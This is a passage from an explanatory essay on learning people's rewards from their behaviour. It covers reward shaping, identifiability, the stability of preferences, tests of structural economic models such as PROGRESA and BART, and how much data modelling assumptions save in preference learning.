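where γ is the discount factor. Along any path, each potential is added once and subtracted once. All that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does, so the bonuses never change which policy is best. Any other kind of bonus changes the best policy in at least some environments.

In the title of Ng, Harada and Russell's paper, "policy invariance" means almost the opposite of what it means in economics. Economists call a parameter policy-invariant if it stays fixed when a government changes the rules. In the paper, the reward changes and the agent's best policy stays fixed. The theorem doesn't imply that a learned reward will remain valid when the environment changes.

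It does imply that an observer cannot tell a reward from a shaped version of it by watching behaviour in one environment. Suppose both paths at the fork lead to the same gate, the person gets 1 for taking the garden path, and there is no discounting. Let the muddy lane have a potential of 5 and everything else a potential of 0. The shaped reward then gives 5 for turning right and −5 for walking from the lane to the gate:

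| Route to the gate | Total true reward | Total shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, through the garden | 1 | 1 |
| Right, through the lane | 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 |

The totals match, so both rewards predict the same 73%. Now builders remove the lane, and turning right leads directly to the gate. If the learner has stored the shaped reward as a fixed number for each action, those numbers still reflect the old layout. Turning right still earns 5 but the charge of −5 never comes, so a robot trained on the reward will avoid the garden. If the learner has stored the formula for F instead, going directly from the fork to the gate earns no bonus, and the robot correctly turns left.

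Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method to address this problem. One network learns to tell the demonstrator's moves from the learner's, while the learner is trained to make its moves indistinguishable. The method splits the first network's score into a reward that depends only on the state and a shaping term, and keeps only the reward for use elsewhere. Fu and colleagues proved that this recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment is deterministic and satisfies a condition on how its states connect. In their experiments, rewards of this kind could be used to retrain an agent after a wall in a maze had moved, and a simulated four-legged robot after it had lost the use of two legs. Rewards that also depended on actions transferred badly. But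 the restriction to states is also a structural assumption, and it is false for anyone who cares about how they reach a result. A nurse may want a patient moved to another bed and also dislike lifting, and a reward that scores only where the patient ends up will omit the nurse's dislike of lifting.

Another ambiguity arises when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a bus is on time on 90% of days and late on 10%, and a passenger's choices imply that taking it is worth 0.8 on average. The passenger may value an on-time bus at 1 and a late one at −1, but values of 0 and 8 would give the same average and predict the same choices. If the bus becomes late half the time, taking it is worth 0 under the first set of values and 4 under the second. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that wherever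 the odds of what follows an action change, for any average value there is a reward that fits the old behaviour exactly and gives the action that value under the new odds. They suggest judging an ambiguity by how the reward will be used. An ambiguity that leaves the best policy unchanged is harmless if a developer trains and uses an agent in the original environment, but it may make the same reward useless in another.

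Some interventions put people in situations that the data doesn't include, and even a reward function that is correct for the old situations may not cover the new ones. Ransom compares the task with predicting gravity on Mars. Dropping objects on Earth gives a good estimate of Earth's gravity, but applying that estimate to Mars requires a theory of how gravity depends on a planet's mass. Similarly, a reward function has to describe what people value in terms that also apply in the new environment, such as time and money for a road that nobody has driven on.

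### Forecasts that do not need the true reward

Economists have worked out which forecasts are unaffected by these ambiguities. Changing the reference payoffs that Magnac and Thesmar's analyst had to assume, while keeping behaviour the same, amounts to shaping the reward. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved that some predictions about interventions are the same for every set of utilities that fits the data. For those predictions, the analyst can use any set that fits, even a false one, and still predict correctly.

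The fork in the path shows how. Take the true reward and its shaped version, which predict the same behaviour with the old layout, and compare three interventions:

| Intervention | Share turning left, true reward | Share turning left, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Charge a fee of 1 for turning left | 50% | 50% |
| Halve the payoff of turning right | 73% | 97% |
| Remove the muddy lane | 73% | 2% |

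The fee takes the same known amount from both rewards, so the difference between them remains a shaping term and cancels as before. Halving the payoff of turning right changes nothing under the true reward, where that payoff is 0, but under the shaped reward it removes 2.5 of the 5 points that would have offset the later charge. Removing the lane prevents the cancellation entirely. In general, if known amounts are added to payoffs and the odds of what follows each action stay the same, predictions do not depend on which of the equivalent utilities the analyst chose. Predicting the effects of proportional changes in payoffs, or of changes in those odds, usually requires more information.

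This is Marschak's Maxim applied to whole reward functions. A developer who wants to predict how people will respond to a small fee may not need to determine what they value. An assistant choosing the best layout for a new building needs to know more about people's values, because the layout changes the consequences of each action. The result also depends on the rest of the model, including the discount factor and the distribution of the random shocks, and it doesn't help if people don't choose the way the model assumes.

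### Whether preferences are stable

The argument for structure assumes that the intervention leaves people's preferences unchanged, which Haavelmo did not take for granted. A consumer who buys more of something after a price cut may come to feel differently about it, and may not return to their old purchases when the price goes back up. Past prices and purchases then do not lie on a single demand curve. Haavelmo suggested adding the consumer's current situation, or even their whole history, to the model, but thought that only trying it could show whether this would produce a stable relation.

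Psychologists have found that preferences can change with the way somebody asks about them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

In preference reversal experiments, people compare a safer bet and a riskier one that are worth almost the same on average. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so a reward function fitted to their choices would rank the bets in the opposite order from one fitted to their prices. The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit this finding in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), but the reversals remained when they paid people real money and tested other possible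 explanations. Wording can also change people's choices. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. When the options described lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a gamble with the same average. When the options described deaths, only 22% preferred the certain option, although the outcomes were identical. Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when asked for one, rather than looking up a stored value.

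In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) gave the traditional economist's reply, which is to treat tastes as stable and explain apparent changes by differences in prices, income, information and acquired skill. On their account, someone who grows fonder of classical music has learned how to listen and now gets more from each hour. This approach is useful because it makes the analyst look for a cause before concluding that tastes have changed. It is less convincing as evidence that tastes are stable, since an analyst can nearly always explain a change afterwards by adding another hidden skill or habit.

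Another reply is that experience removes many of the anomalies. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2003) gave people at a sports-card market one of two items of similar value and let them swap it for the other. Inexperienced traders mostly kept whatever they had received, which suggests that owning an item changed how much they wanted it. Experienced traders were much less reluctant to swap. Preferences about familiar goods may therefore be stable enough to transfer. But developers also want to learn what people value in matters that few have experience deciding.

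Some features of a preference may be stable when others are not. In the experiment where the digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay, almost everyone still offered more for the better of two wines. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". A learner could reasonably transfer the ranking of the wines to a new situation, but not the prices.

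Rust, in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, warns that there may be no parameters that stay fixed under every change of rules, and Heckman (1999) found that economic data had yielded few stable ones. Hurwicz's definition requires only that a parameter stay fixed under the changes being considered. Commuters' dislike of paying can drift over a lifetime, as long as it stays the same between last year's data and next year's toll. For a reward learned from people's answers, the relevant changes include how the question is worded and whether people answer with a choice or a price. A developer can test the effect of these changes by asking about the same options in different ways and checking whether one reward function predicts all the answers.

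## How structural models have fared in economics

Economists have tested structural models by forecasting how people would respond to a change and then comparing the forecasts with what people did. Several well-known forecasts were accurate, but economists still disagree about how far to trust these models, mainly because they require so many assumptions. A randomised experiment can measure a programme's effect with far fewer assumptions.

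### The dispute over assumptions

Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010) that research on people and firms had become much more credible over the previous two decades. They gave most of the credit to "better research designs" and little to better models. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives a treatment, so the treated and untreated groups are alike on average and comparing them measures the treatment's effect. Where a trial is impossible, researchers look for an event that assigned people to groups in a similar way. If a popular school fills its places by lottery, for example, researchers can measure the average effect of winning a place by comparing winners with losers, without a theory of how parents choose schools.

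Defenders of structural models replied that experiments need assumptions too. Keane, in *A Structural Perspective on the Experimentalist School* (2010), complained of the "false sense of certainty" that experimental work conveys. In *Structural vs. atheoretic approaches to econometrics* (2010), he argued that the two approaches differ less in the number of assumptions they require than in how openly researchers state them. For instance, the school lottery's results can be used to predict the effect on next year's winners only if those winners resemble this year's, and to predict the effect of doubling the school's size only if the teaching stays as good.

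Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston raised a different problem in *Taking the Dogma out of Econometrics* (2010). Sometimes people need to predict the effects of a change that may never have happened before, as when a regulator has to judge a merger between two particular firms. A structural model can be used to predict people's likely responses to a new change from their responses to past ones. Todd and Wolpin (2020) describe a related limitation of trials in *The Best of Both Worlds*. Trials are expensive, so most test a single version of a programme and reveal little about the costs and benefits of other versions.

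Wolpin (2013), in *The Limits of Inference without Theory*, made the longest case for explicit models. He observed that every paper in the first issue of a new applied economics journal drew inferences from data, but none contained an explicit model of people's behaviour. One of his examples is a well-known experiment on class size. Parents may help less with homework once their child is in a smaller class, in which case the experiment measures the combined effect of better teaching and less help at home. The result might not hold in a town where parents respond differently, and a researcher without a model of how parents respond would have no way to adjust it.

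### Job training and the case for experiments

Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of job training helped turn many economists towards experiments. A programme called National Supported Work trained disadvantaged unemployed people in American cities and chose the trainees at random, so LaLonde knew the average effect of the training from the trial. He then ignored the trial's control group and compared the trainees with people from two national surveys, as a researcher without a trial would have to, applying the standard statistical corrections for differences between the groups. According to Todd and Wolpin, the resulting estimates varied too widely to be useful and often differed substantially from the trial's result.

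A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose the trainees' average earnings rise from $2,000 a year to $6,000, but would have risen to $5,000 without the training, so the true effect is $1,000. Meanwhile, the average earnings of the people in the survey rise from $12,000 to $13,000. A researcher who compares the two groups' earnings after the training will conclude that it lowered the trainees' average earnings by $7,000 a year, and one who compares the increases will conclude that it raised them by $3,000. The first estimate is right only if the two groups would have earned the same without the training, and the second only if their earnings would have risen by the same amount. Neither condition holds here, and more survey data would not correct either estimate.

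Later researchers tried to rescue the methods. James Heckman and Joseph Hotz proposed applying each method to earnings from before the programme, when the true effect had to be zero, and discarding any method that found an effect. This narrowed the range of estimates, but the range remained wide. Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the trial's answer by matching trainees to survey respondents who seemed about as likely to take part. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd then found that this success depended heavily on which trainees Dehejia and Wahba had included, and that most methods, even ordinary regression, did well on the same subset. In a second training trial, matching worked only when the researchers had the same kind of data on both groups, drew both groups from the same local labour markets, and had detailed information about why people took part.

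LaLonde's result is strong evidence against trusting a correction for unseen differences between people just because it is standard, but weaker evidence against structural forecasting. Some of the methods he tested included an equation for who joins the programme, but the simple comparisons of earnings did not model what the trainees wanted, and none of the methods had to predict the effect of a programme that did not yet exist.

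### Forecasting the response to something new

Daniel McFadden made a forecast of that kind for BART, the San Francisco area's rapid-transit railway, before it opened. With no past passenger counts to work from, he used a random utility model, which belongs to the same family as the Boltzmann formula in reward learning. He described each way of travelling by features such as time and cost, estimated from people's existing choices how much each feature mattered, and used those weights to calculate the utility of the new option.

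Suppose commuters have the weights from the toll road example, 0.1 per minute and 0.5 per dollar. They can drive in 30 minutes for $4 or take a 50-minute bus ride for $1. A planned train would take 45 minutes and cost $3.

| | Utility | Share before the train | Predicted share with the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −5 | 62% | 51% |
| Bus | −5.5 | 38% | 31% |
| Train | −6 | – | 19% |

McFadden later compared his forecast with actual BART ridership, and the two were close. That is good evidence for the model's prediction of total demand, but the model also has to predict where the passengers come from. Because it assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, it predicts that the train in the example will take the same proportion of drivers as of bus passengers. If most of the train's passengers came from the buses, the forecast of train use could be right while the forecast of road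 traffic was wrong.

Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise (1992) ran a similar test on a large American company that had temporarily offered its older workers a bonus for retiring. They fitted several models to records from before the offer and compared the models' forecasts with the number of workers who left. Rust reports that the structural models were much more accurate than the reduced-form ones, though he could not tell whether the study influenced the company's retirement plans.

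The best-known test used PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid families whose children attended school. The government randomised which villages took part while it evaluated the programme. Wolpin and Todd (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, modelled how parents decide whether to have children and whether to send them to school. They fitted the model only to data from the control group and from the treatment group before the programme began, so none of these families had received the subsidy. Their predictions of the subsidy's effect tracked the experimental results, and Rust calls them reasonably accurate.

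A model can predict the effect of a subsidy that nobody in its data has received if the cost of going to school varies for some other reason. Suppose 62% of children attend school in villages where a child could earn 100 pesos a week, and 73% in otherwise identical villages where a child could earn 80. If parents care only about the difference in money between school and work, a subsidy of 20 pesos a week should raise attendance in the high-wage villages to 73%. But parents might respond differently to money from the government than to their child's wages, and data from families without a subsidy could not show this. Comparing the model's predictions with the trial's results was a real test because the trial could have shown such a difference.

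Angrist and Pischke drew a different lesson from the same programme. They quoted the economist Paul Gertler, who credited the PROGRESA trial with persuading some thirty countries to adopt similar payments. But Wolpin's book uses the model to compare the cost-effectiveness of seven other subsidy designs, which would otherwise have required the expense of seven more trials. Those forecasts are less certain than the one Wolpin and Todd checked, because each relies on parts of the model that their check may not have tested.

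*Education Choices in Mexico* (Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, 2010) used the trial differently, fitting a structural model to families with and without the subsidy. The subsidy then provides information about how much money matters to parents, but no group is left to check the forecast. Todd and Wolpin suggest first holding out one group to test the model, then refitting it to everyone. Holding out a group also guards against researchers who keep adjusting the model, perhaps unintentionally, until it fits all the available data.

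### A short list of successes

In 2014, almost four decades after Lucas's critique, Rust wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether structural models had made forecasts for governments much more reliable. He knew of few cases in which such a model had measurably improved a decision, and several of the clearest came from private companies. He and Sungjin Cho studied a car rental company and found it was replacing its cars too soon. Their model predicted higher profits if the company kept its cars longer and rented out the older ones at a discount. The company tried this in a controlled experiment, and the results agreed with the prediction.

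Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair studied salespeople who sold contact lenses on commission. The company capped commissions, and the researchers' model showed that the best salespeople slacked off once they reached the cap. Misra and Nair designed a plan with a lower sales quota and no cap. The company adopted it, and revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year.

These results are impressive, but supporters of the approach chose the examples, and a company has little reason to publicise a model that lost it money. Among the failures, Rust mentions auctions that leading economists had helped design, which went badly because the designers had wrongly assumed that bidders would not collude.

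Rust also explained why progress had been slow. In his research on disability benefits, far fewer eligible people on low incomes applied than his model predicted, so he added the stigma of claiming to the model, which then fitted the data. But politicians can increase that stigma by portraying claimants as cheats, so an estimate of it made before such a campaign may be too low afterwards. Computation is another obstacle. A model in which people keep track of ten variables, each with ten possible values, has ten billion possible situations, so researchers usually have to simplify it. When people respond to one another, the theory may also allow too many outcomes. Rust and two colleagues found that even a simple model of competing firms can have hundreds of millions of equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour in which no firm could do better by changing only its own plan. The theory doesn't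 determine which of them will occur. Rust nevertheless agreed with Wolpin that economists have more to gain from testing and improving their theories than from doing without them.

### Economic models against flexible algorithms

A successful forecast does not show that a less structured method would have failed. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) compared economic models directly with machine-learning algorithms, using data from 44 groups of participants in experiments on risk. Each participant stated their certainty equivalent for a gamble with two possible prizes, which is the certain payment they would value as much as the gamble. For example, someone who would be equally happy with $3 for certain and with a gamble that has an even chance of paying $10 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of $3.

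One economic model was expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each prize by its probability. The version that Andrews and colleagues used has a single parameter, which controls how quickly extra money loses its appeal. The other was cumulative prospect theory, which has four parameters and also allows people to treat losses differently from gains and to distort probabilities. It replaces the probability p of the larger prize with a weight:

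w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If δ and γ are both 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ falls to 0.5 and δ stays at 1, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 9% and a 99% chance gets about 91%, so the person overweights unlikely outcomes and underweights near-certain ones.

The main algorithm was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions about prizes and probabilities to sort gambles into groups, then predicts the average answer in each group. The researchers also tested kernel regression, which gives the most weight to people's answers to similar gambles. Neither algorithm contains a theory of how people respond to risk.

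When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested the methods on people from the same group, both algorithms beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, though the margins were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger.

They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by a benchmark for the new group:

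normalised error = error on the new group / smallest error of any method fitted to the new group

A value of 1 means the method lost nothing by learning from different people, and a value of 2 means its error was twice the benchmark.

| Method | 5th percentile of normalised error | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

The random forest and prospect theory did equally well in favourable cases. In the worst 5% of cases, the random forest's error was at least 6.42 times the benchmark, compared with 2.62 for prospect theory. If a new pair of groups comes from the same population as these 44, each method's range has at least an 81% chance of containing its error for that pair. The algorithms improved relative to the economic models when they learned from three groups instead of one, but still did worse.

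Andrews and colleagues tested an obvious explanation, that the random forest had learned quirks of the people it trained on. They used 30 of the groups, which came from a single study in 30 countries. People in 29 of these countries had valued the same 27 gambles, and people in the other had valued 23 of them. If the algorithms were learning local quirks, they should have transferred badly between countries. Instead, the ranges of raw error were indistinguishable across the methods. When the researchers divided the errors by a benchmark, some difference remained, but prospect theory and the random forest were closer than before.

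The algorithms therefore did worse on new gambles than on new people. Suppose a method has seen only one gamble, an even chance of $10 or nothing, which one group of people valued at $3. A second group values the same gamble at $4. Expected utility and a decision tree both predict $3, which is $1 too low. A third group values a different gamble, a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, at $11. The tree can only predict $3 again. Expected utility uses the first group's valuation to estimate how quickly the value of extra money declines, and from that predicts just under $11 for the new gamble.

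The gap was largest when the training data hardly varied. In three of the groups, the gambles had different probabilities but always the same two prizes. After training on one of these groups, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times after training on one of the other groups. The forest had no data on how value changes with the prizes. Prospect theory could still extrapolate to other prizes because it assumes a formula for how value depends on money.

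Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, places the close contest within groups in a wider literature. Her survey describes a measure called completeness, which is the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that a model achieves:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − best possible error)

A model's completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that it achieves. If a naive guess has an error of 10, the best possible prediction has an error of 6 and an economic model has an error of 6.4, the model is 90% complete. Researchers often use a flexible algorithm to estimate the best possible error. By this measure, economic models were nearly complete in several studies of how people value gambles and choose between them, and in one study of average cooperation in repeated games.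 A more flexible formula would have predicted those data only slightly better, although the algorithms might have outperformed the economic models with more data.

Even a complete model can predict poorly if it lacks important information. If people's answers depend on how a gamble is worded, for example, recording the wording is a better remedy than looking for a new utility function.

These comparisons also favour economic theory because three numbers describe each gamble completely, and researchers developed prospect theory to explain choices between gambles much like these. Nobody has a comparably well-tested formula for how people value a conversation or a piece of advice, and an assumed formula helps with unfamiliar options only if it is roughly right about them.

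### What carries over to reward learning

Developers can test a learned reward function in the same way, by changing the prices or the available options and checking its predictions. The results of Andrews and colleagues also suggest that structure will matter most when the new choices are unlike those the reward function was learned from. For example, a reward function learned from short car journeys probably needs more structure to predict choices between long train journeys than to predict choices between short car journeys in another town.

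Predicting behaviour accurately still wouldn't show that the inferred reward is correct. Suppose prospect theory accurately predicts that someone will overpay for lottery tickets. She may misjudge her chances, or she may enjoy hoping for a win. An assistant that buys tickets for her should correct for the overpayment in the first case and accept it in the second. Both explanations imply the same certainty equivalents, so prospect theory's predictive success, whether within groups or across them, doesn't help the assistant decide which to do.

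Even the trial in Mexico leaves much of the parents' utility function unchecked. A subsidy adds a known sum to the payoff of attending school, much like the fee in the example of the fork in the path, so some false utility functions would give the same forecast as the true one. The trial could expose a wrong assumption about how parents respond to money, but it couldn't establish how much they value education for its own sake.

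Rust turned to private companies partly because profit is easy to measure. Most public programmes have winners and losers, and there is no agreed way to add up their gains and losses. The rental company could check his advice against its accounts, but a developer has no comparable record of what a person values and can only collect more of the person's behaviour.

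## How much data structure saves

An assumption about people saves data because it leaves fewer quantities to estimate, but a false one adds an error of its own. Statisticians weigh the two effects by splitting a model's expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = variance + squared bias

The variance measures how much the estimate changes between samples of the same size. The bias is the difference between the truth and the average estimate over many such samples. More data reduces the variance but not a bias caused by a false assumption.

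Suppose each observation contains noise with a variance of 1. The average of n observations then has a variance of 1/n, and a model that estimates d separate numbers from the same n observations has a total variance of roughly d/n. Compare a structured model that has 3 parameters and a squared bias of 0.01 with a flexible model that has 100 parameters and no bias:

| Observations (n) | Structured model, 3/n + 0.01 | Flexible model, 100/n |
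|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.1 |
| 9,700 | 0.0103 | 0.0103 |
| 100,000 | 0.01003 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010003 | 0.0001 |

The errors are equal when 97/n = 0.01, which gives n = 9,700. Below that number the structured model is more accurate even though its assumption is false, and above it the flexible model is. In general, the break-even point is

n = noise variance × extra parameters / squared bias

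An analyst knows n and can estimate the noise by asking people the same question twice. The number of parameters is a rougher guide, because a large neural network's variance can be much smaller than its parameter count suggests. The squared bias is the hardest term to estimate, because it depends on a truth nobody has observed. If the squared bias were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the structured model would be more accurate up to n = 97,000, and if it were 0.1, only up to n = 970.

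Testing a model on new choices can fail to reveal its bias. Suppose people pick an option 73% of the time, and a model predicts 63% however much data it gets. Its squared bias is 0.01. Individual choices are partly random, so even a perfect model would have an average squared error of 0.197, and this one has 0.207. An analyst who sees 0.207 cannot tell that some of this error is avoidable until another model does better.

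### Weaker assumptions about comparisons

Weakening an assumption does not always require much more data. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies how accurately an analyst can estimate the probability that people prefer one item to another, for every pair in a set of m items. (This is Nihar Shah, not the Shah who studied learned biases.) In the basic set-up, the analyst sees one comparison of each pair, so 100 items give 4,950 comparisons. With no assumptions, the analyst must estimate each probability from a single comparison, and the average error does not shrink as the set grows. The Bradley-Terry model instead computes all 4,950 probabilities from 100 rewards, one per item, and each reward affects 99 comparisons. Its average squared error is of order 1/m when the model is true.

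Strong stochastic transitivity is a much weaker assumption. It requires only that the items have some ranking, and that if A ranks above B, A beats every other item at least as often as B does. It assumes no rewards or link function. Psychologists have also studied two weaker conditions, which apply when A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Moderate transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of those two probabilities. Weak transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time.

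Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The assumptions then differ in how much they imply about a choice between A and C:

| Assumption | How often people prefer A to C |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 60% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |

Shah and colleagues proved that under strong transitivity, the best method's worst-case error lies between a constant times 1/m and a constant times (log m)²/m. Apart from the logarithms, this is the Bradley-Terry rate. The rates are close because strong transitivity orders the probabilities. In a table with the items in rank order, they never fall along a row or rise down a column. Since no probability can exceed 1, each row can have only a few large jumps, so most neighbouring entries are close together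 and the analyst can average over blocks of them. The analyst must also estimate the ranking from the data, but two items that are hard to rank usually have similar rows, so swapping them adds little error.

The two assumptions may need different amounts of data even though they share a rate. Rates ignore constant factors, and (log m)² is about 21 for 100 items, so the guarantee for strong transitivity could be much looser in a small study. If the analyst sees only a random fraction p of the pairs, both rates worsen by a factor of 1/p.

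Moderate transitivity saves almost no data in the worst case, even if the analyst already knows the ranking. Suppose the items are numbered by rank, and all pairs are evenly matched except those in which an odd-numbered item ranks above an even-numbered one. Any item ranked between the two items in such a pair is evenly matched with one of them, so moderate transitivity requires only that the odd-numbered item win at least half the time. About a quarter of all pairs can then have any win probability from 50% to 100%, regardless of the others. Comparing one of these pairs once reveals little about its probability, and comparing other pairs doesn't help. Weak transitivity permits all of these cases and more, so it cannot save more data.

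Real choices may satisfy only the weaker conditions. Suppose a traveller chooses a trip to Paris over one to Rome 60% of the time, and almost always prefers Paris with a free coffee to Paris without one, but the coffee hardly affects her choice between Paris and Rome. Paris ranks above Rome, so under strong transitivity plain Paris should beat Paris with coffee at least as often as Rome does. But plain Paris almost never beats it, while Rome does about 40% of the time. Her choices satisfy moderate transitivity, which does not guarantee any saving in data. Still, strong transitivity has a better record than models with a fixed formula. Shah and colleagues cite several experiments that reject such formulas, and the paper on one of them adds that strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny".

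### Four cars and one score

A formula can fail even when strong transitivity holds. Shah and colleagues give the example of four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, with car 1 the most comfortable and car 4 the least. If one car goes at least 10 kilometres further per litre, buyers always choose it. Otherwise they usually choose the more comfortable car, with these probabilities:

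| | Against car 2 | Against car 3 | Against car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 chosen | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Car 2 chosen | – | 87.5% | 100% |
| Car 3 chosen | – | – | 62.5% |

These choices satisfy strong transitivity, but no model that gives each car a single score w can reproduce them. Buyers prefer car 1 to car 2 more strongly than car 3 to car 4, so such a model needs

w₁ − w₂ > w₃ − w₄

Adding w₂ − w₃ to both sides gives

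w₁ − w₃ > w₂ − w₄

Buyers should therefore choose car 1 over car 3 at least as often as car 2 over car 4. Instead, they choose car 1 over car 3 87.5% of the time and car 2 over car 4 100% of the time. Changing the link function does not help, because the argument assumes only that a larger difference in score never lowers the probability of choice. Whatever scores the analyst picks, at least one of the four predicted probabilities in the argument will be off by 6 percentage points or more.

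If the market contains many cars of each type, the same contradiction arises for every set of four cars with one of each type. The average error of any single-score model therefore stays above a fixed amount, however many cars and comparisons the analyst adds. A model that assumes only strong transitivity has no such minimum error. In simulations, Shah and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a simpler case, where people chose the better item 90% of the time however large the gap between the items. The error of a standard model with a bell-shaped error distribution stayed constant, because in that model mistakes become rarer as the gap grows.

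The extra flexibility requires more computation. A computer can fit the Bradley-Terry model quickly by improving an estimate step by step until it reaches the single best solution. The most accurate method for strong transitivity has to search over rankings, and even 20 items can be ranked in about 2.4 billion billion ways. Shah and colleagues suspected, but did not prove, that no fast algorithm could do this search in general. The fast method they analysed for the whole class has a worst-case error of order 1/√m, where m is the number of items. With 10,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for the most accurate method.

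However, a narrower model can be slower to fit. In *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths describe a buyer who accepts a car if it has enough of the features he cares about. To identify those features, an analyst must give each feature a weight of 0 or 1. Finding weights that fit the buyer's choices is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case. If the weights can be any numbers, a computer can quickly find a rule that predicts well, but the weights may not show which features the buyer cares about.

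Strong transitivity also provides less than a reward function does. A ranking is enough to choose the best of several certain outcomes, but not to choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. That choice depends on how much better A is than B and how much worse C is. A ranking also doesn't cover items that nobody has compared, whereas a reward model that scores items by their features can score new ones.

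### Experiments on human choices

Researchers have measured how much data a psychological theory saves in predicting people's choices between gambles. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) started with BEAST, a model that combines a gamble's expected value with four common tendencies, such as assuming the worst outcome or avoiding regret. They used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each gamble in about 100,000 generated pairs. Then they trained a neural network on those predictions and adjusted it in small steps to fit real people's choices.

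They first tested the network on a public competition with 60 pairs of gambles for training and 30 for testing. An ordinary neural network trained on the raw data had a mean squared error of 0.0739, or a typical error of about 27 percentage points in predicting the share of people who chose a gamble. BEAST alone had an error of 0.0099, or about 10 points. The pre-trained network had an error of 0.0053, or about 7 points, and beat the best earlier method by 24%. But 30 test problems is a small sample, and Bourgin and colleagues showed that BEAST's score varied widely even across samples of 210.

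They therefore collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with about 243,000 choices on 13,006 pairs of gambles. They used 80% of the pairs for training and varied how many of those the networks could see:

| Share of the training data | Error without pre-training | Error with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 100 pairs) | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| 100% (about 10,400 pairs) | 0.00947 | 0.00945 |

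With about 4% of the training data, the pre-trained network had an error of 0.0138, slightly lower than the 0.0141 of a random forest trained on all of it. The benefit of pre-training fell to 0.0009 with a quarter of the data and 0.0003 with half. BEAST's assumptions gave the network a good starting point but did not restrict what it could learn later, so training on real choices could gradually correct whatever BEAST got wrong.

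In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues tested the assumptions one at a time on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles. They built neural networks that could learn any smooth curve for, say, the utility of money, but had to combine the results as a given theory requires. The table shows how often each network, after training on about 9,000 pairs, correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

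| Model | What determines a gamble's value | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | the utility of each prize, weighted by its probability | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | the utility of each prize, weighted by a distorted probability | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | two utility curves and two weighting curves, in a blend that depends on both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | anything about either gamble | 84.81% |

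Which models performed best depended on the amount of data. With as few problems as earlier experiments had used, theories designed by people tended to beat the networks, and BEAST beat every other model. The network that learned its own utility curve needed about a quarter of the data to beat the curves that researchers had proposed, and the corresponding network for prospect theory needed about a fifth. With still more data, the less constrained networks outperformed the more constrained ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that scarce data may have kept psychological theories simple.

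The largest improvement came from dropping the assumption that a gamble has the same value whatever the alternative is. The Bradley-Terry model also makes this assumption. The mixture of theories drops it too, but imposes more structure in its place by using familiar kinds of curve and handling obviously inferior gambles separately. It predicted new problems about as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data. Reichman and colleagues conclude more generally that a theory can match an unconstrained network's accuracy with less data if its assumptions match the pattern the network learns.

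Some of what the networks learned may have been peculiar to the dataset. Thomas, Straub and colleagues compared several models and datasets in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024) and found that participants in choices13k were unusually close to indifferent when one gamble was plainly better than the other. They suspected that the cause was extra noise in people's decisions, and a model that adds such noise supported this. For example, if a fifth of participants click at random and 95% of the rest choose the better gamble, only 86% of all participants will choose it. Peterson and colleagues had found some of the largest gaps between their best network and classical theory on gambles of this kind.

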